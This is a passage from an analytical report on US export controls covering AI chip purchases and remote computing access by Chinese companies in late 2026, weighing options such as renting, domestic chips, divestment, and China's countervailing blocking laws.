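Trade lawyers and industry insiders told the South China Morning Post that the guidance was more a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). They expected its practical effect to be much smaller than the political argument over it suggested. Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries were already unable to buy advanced chips freely.

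Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called it a "HUGE problem" that BIS had needed to issue the guidance at all, because its non-enforcement policy had made it possible for Chinese subsidiaries to buy AI chips.

If the lawyers are right that the guidance changed nothing, a Chinese group needs BIS's temporary relief to keep using any ".a" chips that a subsidiary bought in 2025 without a license or license exception. To defend those purchases, the group has to argue that the guidance did change something.

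### The options in December 2026

| Option | Main rule | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Buy through a subsidiary | Headquarters test, plus a destination requirement in some countries | License required, with a presumption of denial |
| Rent from a foreign operator | § 744.24 | No license up to 12,000,000 TPP |
| Rent chips for recommender systems | Exclusion from § 744.24 | Available for that work only |
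| Buy weaker chips | ECCN thresholds and BIS letters to manufacturers | Available for some chips |
| Buy H200s for use in China | January 2026 licensing policy | Eligible for case-by-case review, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Use Chinese-made chips | General Prohibition Ten and the foundry rules | The large groups' main alternative, but in short supply |
| Move the headquarters or sell the subsidiary | Headquarters test and Chinese approval rules | Possible, but slow and hard to reverse |

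#### Buying with a license

A Chinese group could free a subsidiary in Frankfurt from the license requirement by selling it to a local owner. This would not work for a subsidiary in Dubai or Johor, because chip exports to those places also require a license based on the destination.

There is no public sign that BIS has approved an ordinary purchase of this kind since May, although license decisions are confidential. Even with a license, a buyer might not get chips quickly while Nvidia's suspension of shipments to Southeast Asia lasts. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes the suspension as temporary.

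Groups that already own chips abroad may also need a license to use them for their own parent. Section 744.24 covers data centers that provide computing power to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent, and it has no obvious exception for data centers in the same group. On that wording, a Chinese-owned site in Johor with 95 H200 servers would exceed the threshold by serving its own parent. Like an independent operator, it would then need a license by 17 February 2027, but its application would probably face the presumption of denial. The group should ask BIS how this requirement fits with the May relief for installed chips.

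#### Renting

Renting computing power was the most useful option until November. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

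Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is unlikely to explain most of the delay. A source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to better defenses against distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one), but said the rule could push the release into 2027.

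Z.AI has meanwhile tried to get more from a smaller model. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If that holds up in use, the company will have to rent less computing power.

Larger groups expect to lose capacity too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba said it might affect some of its data-center expansion abroad. Neither company has announced that it is giving up overseas capacity. ChinaTechNews reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are waiting to see how strictly the US enforces the rule before deciding how much money to move.

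A group can still rent below the threshold, or ask its operator to apply for a license to exceed it. It can also rent servers in the United States, where § 744.24 does not apply, but it would then depend on US politicians continuing to tolerate the arrangement.

#### Recommender systems

The exclusion for commercial recommender systems could be valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on choosing videos for each user, and to Alibaba's shopping sites. BIS excluded these systems from the new control on data centers, but not from the headquarters test. A ByteDance subsidiary could therefore rent many servers in Johor to rank videos, but it would need a license to buy them for the same work.

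Chinese groups have a clear incentive to move recommender work to separate servers, because the exclusion would then leave the whole 12,000,000 TPP allowance for training and running AI models. So far there are no public reports of a group doing this.

#### Weaker chips

Some data-center chips fall outside ECCN 3A090. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368. At the chip's relatively low performance density, a TPP of 2,400 would have put it in the ".b" tier. The H20 calculates slowly, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models.

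A chip below the published thresholds can still require a license. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed one to send H20s, or chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China or to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there. BIS can impose such a requirement on a manufacturer by letter without changing the thresholds. A subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore has to check the ECCN and ask the manufacturer about any such restrictions.

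License Exception NAC can cover ".b" chips such as the L40 in countries where it is still available. These chips count toward the threshold in § 744.24, while chips outside 3A090 do not. There is little public evidence that the large groups have used either kind at their foreign sites since May, perhaps because they went abroad mainly to train models on the strongest chips.

#### H200s for use in China

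The January 2026 policy made the H200 easier to license for export to Shanghai than to Johor, so a group could in principle move its work back to China, but that option has nearly disappeared. Chan reports that in November Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, even though the US government had approved some sales to China. Chinese regulators had already discouraged the purchases.

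AMD's MI325X is still an option, but a buyer would need approval from both governments.

#### Chinese-made chips

The clearest change since November is a shift toward Chinese suppliers. Tencent is considering moving as much as half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to them, according to two sources cited by ChinaTechNews. The three groups have different plans:

| Group | Where more of the money may go |
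|---|---|
| Tencent | Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, with Huawei remaining its largest Chinese supplier |
| Alibaba | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Its own chips, while continuing to buy from Huawei and Cambricon |

Limited supply may prevent the groups from carrying out these intentions for 2027. China's leading foundry, SMIC, has struggled to expand its output. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and is generally steering them toward 28- and 40-nanometer processes. It is doing so because the November rule closed a route that had let some designers avoid individual licenses. Chips made with those processes would be far less efficient than Nvidia's. The rule therefore pushes Chinese groups toward domestic chips but also makes some of those chips harder to manufacture.

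Three sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-center capacity. Neither the slowdown nor a lower target would be necessary if providers were only shifting their spending from Nvidia to Huawei. Lau is more optimistic about the long run and says China's chip industry is progressing very fast.

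Foreign subsidiaries face an additional legal risk if they install these chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that Chinese companies had probably designed or made certain advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, in violation of the EAR. Anyone who uses these chips, in any country, could therefore breach General Prohibition Ten. A subsidiary in Frankfurt may have a bank or an American customer that will not accept that risk, even if a data center in Hangzhou might.

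#### Moving the headquarters or selling the subsidiary

A group that genuinely moves its headquarters to Singapore, and has no Chinese parent above it, appears to fall outside the headquarters test. Tencent or Alibaba would have to move the senior executives who run a business based mainly in China, which is hard to imagine. A start-up can relocate more easily.

Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. The review shows that a company can still need Beijing's cooperation after moving its headquarters out of China.

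Selling a subsidiary is simpler because only the subsidiary's parent has to change. If a Hangzhou group sold its Frankfurt data center to a German fund, the data center could buy new chips without triggering the headquarters test. The group could rent capacity from it, but only up to the threshold unless the data center obtained a license. The sale would not cure any violation in the purchase of the data center's existing chips, so the fund would want to see the export records.

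A sale also has to transfer real control. Megaspeed changed on paper from a Chinese-owned subsidiary to a Singaporean company, but it still came under US criminal investigation. No large Chinese group is publicly known to have moved its headquarters or sold a foreign data-center subsidiary in response to the guidance or the November rule.

### Beijing's response and the conflict of laws

China's Commerce Ministry criticized the May guidance as an abuse of export controls that disrupted the global chip supply chain. After the November rule, a ministry spokesperson went further, saying that the US had departed from an "important consensus" between the two countries' leaders and that China would take countermeasures if the US persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

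The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is China's usual term for a country applying its own law to business elsewhere. Neither the Foreign Ministry nor the Commerce Ministry named a countermeasure in those statements or told companies to disregard the rule. They also left room for negotiation, and the Commerce Ministry asked the US to return to consultation.

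Even so, China already has laws that could penalize a company for complying with the US restrictions or for handing over the information BIS wants.

#### Blocking rules and lawsuits

The Commerce Ministry's 2021 blocking rules cover foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from trading with companies in a third country. A restriction on a Shanghai company renting servers from a Malaysian operator fits that description closely. The Shanghai company must report it to the ministry within 30 days. The ministry can then issue an order prohibiting compliance with the foreign law, and a Chinese company that suffers losses can sue someone who complies anyway. A company that needs to comply can apply for an exemption, and the ministry normally decides within 30 days.

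The reporting duty applies to Chinese citizens and organizations. This includes a parent company in Shanghai, but does not clearly include its subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law applies even without such an order. It forbids any organization or individual to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organizations, and lets those affected sue. A supplier could argue that an export license requirement is an ordinary trade control, but the customer could answer that the headquarters test treats two identical data centers differently because one has a Chinese parent. Beijing has kept developing these powers, including through implementing regulations in March 2025, so companies need up-to-date advice on Chinese law.

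#### Ownership and user data

Under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, companies in China need official approval before giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement agency. Fines can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data. BIS both issues licenses and enforces the EAR, so a company can't safely assume that a license application falls outside these rules. The same applies to giving the data to a supplier that will pass it on to BIS.

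The subsidiary can reduce the problem by starting with records that are already outside China, such as a listed parent's annual report. A list of engineers in Hangzhou who will use the servers is much more sensitive, and the group should seek approval before sending it. The group should not copy data abroad just to avoid needing approval, because Chinese rules also restrict some data transfers out of the country.

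#### Managing both sets of rules

Chinese law does not excuse a breach of the EAR, so a supplier still can't ship without the ownership documents.

The supplier has more control over how it handles the customer. Suppose a Malaysian operator with an office in Shanghai rents 150 H200 servers to a Hangzhou company. If the operator abruptly cancels the contract because the customer is Chinese, the customer has a good basis for a lawsuit. The operator would be in a stronger position if it applied for a license, offered to keep providing capacity up to the threshold, and relied on a contract term that makes the rest of the service conditional on export approval. These steps may not defeat a claim in a Chinese court, but they would show that the operator tried to preserve the contract.

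New contracts can also specify where the parties will resolve disputes. Arbitration in Singapore would give both sides a neutral forum, although a Chinese court might still hear a claim under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A supplier with no staff or assets in China has less to fear from a judgment there.

### Partners, lenders and landlords

The restrictions also affect companies with no Chinese owner. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion, for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. No cancellations have been reported, but banks are demanding export-control clauses before they lend. Such a clause might let the bank stop further payments if the operator loses access to chips, leaving it with a half-equipped building.

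Malaysia has a lot at stake, having attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). Projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI are the most exposed, and investors and lenders are reassessing the risks in Johor. In late November, the government was preparing an advisory for data-center operators after the US blacklisted companies in the country.

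Operators are looking for other customers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, as saying that Asian data centers are "trying to broker it into the US". The company's index for Nvidia's B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 per chip-hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. On 1,000 chips rented all year, the difference would be about $4.6 million. The fall began around the time of the rule, but rental prices can move for many reasons, and one month is a short period to judge by.

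A landlord that provides only the building and power is less directly exposed to the EAR, but it can lose the tenant. If a Chinese subsidiary has leased 10 megawatts for servers it can no longer buy, it may ask to reduce the lease or sublet the space. The landlord should check whether the lease can be ended if an export license is refused, and who pays for the reserved power in the meantime.

A non-Chinese partner in a joint venture could buy enough of the Chinese partner's shares to take control, and the headquarters test might then no longer block new purchases. It would still have to find other customers for the capacity that the Chinese partner had planned to use, because that partner's access would count toward the limit in § 744.24.
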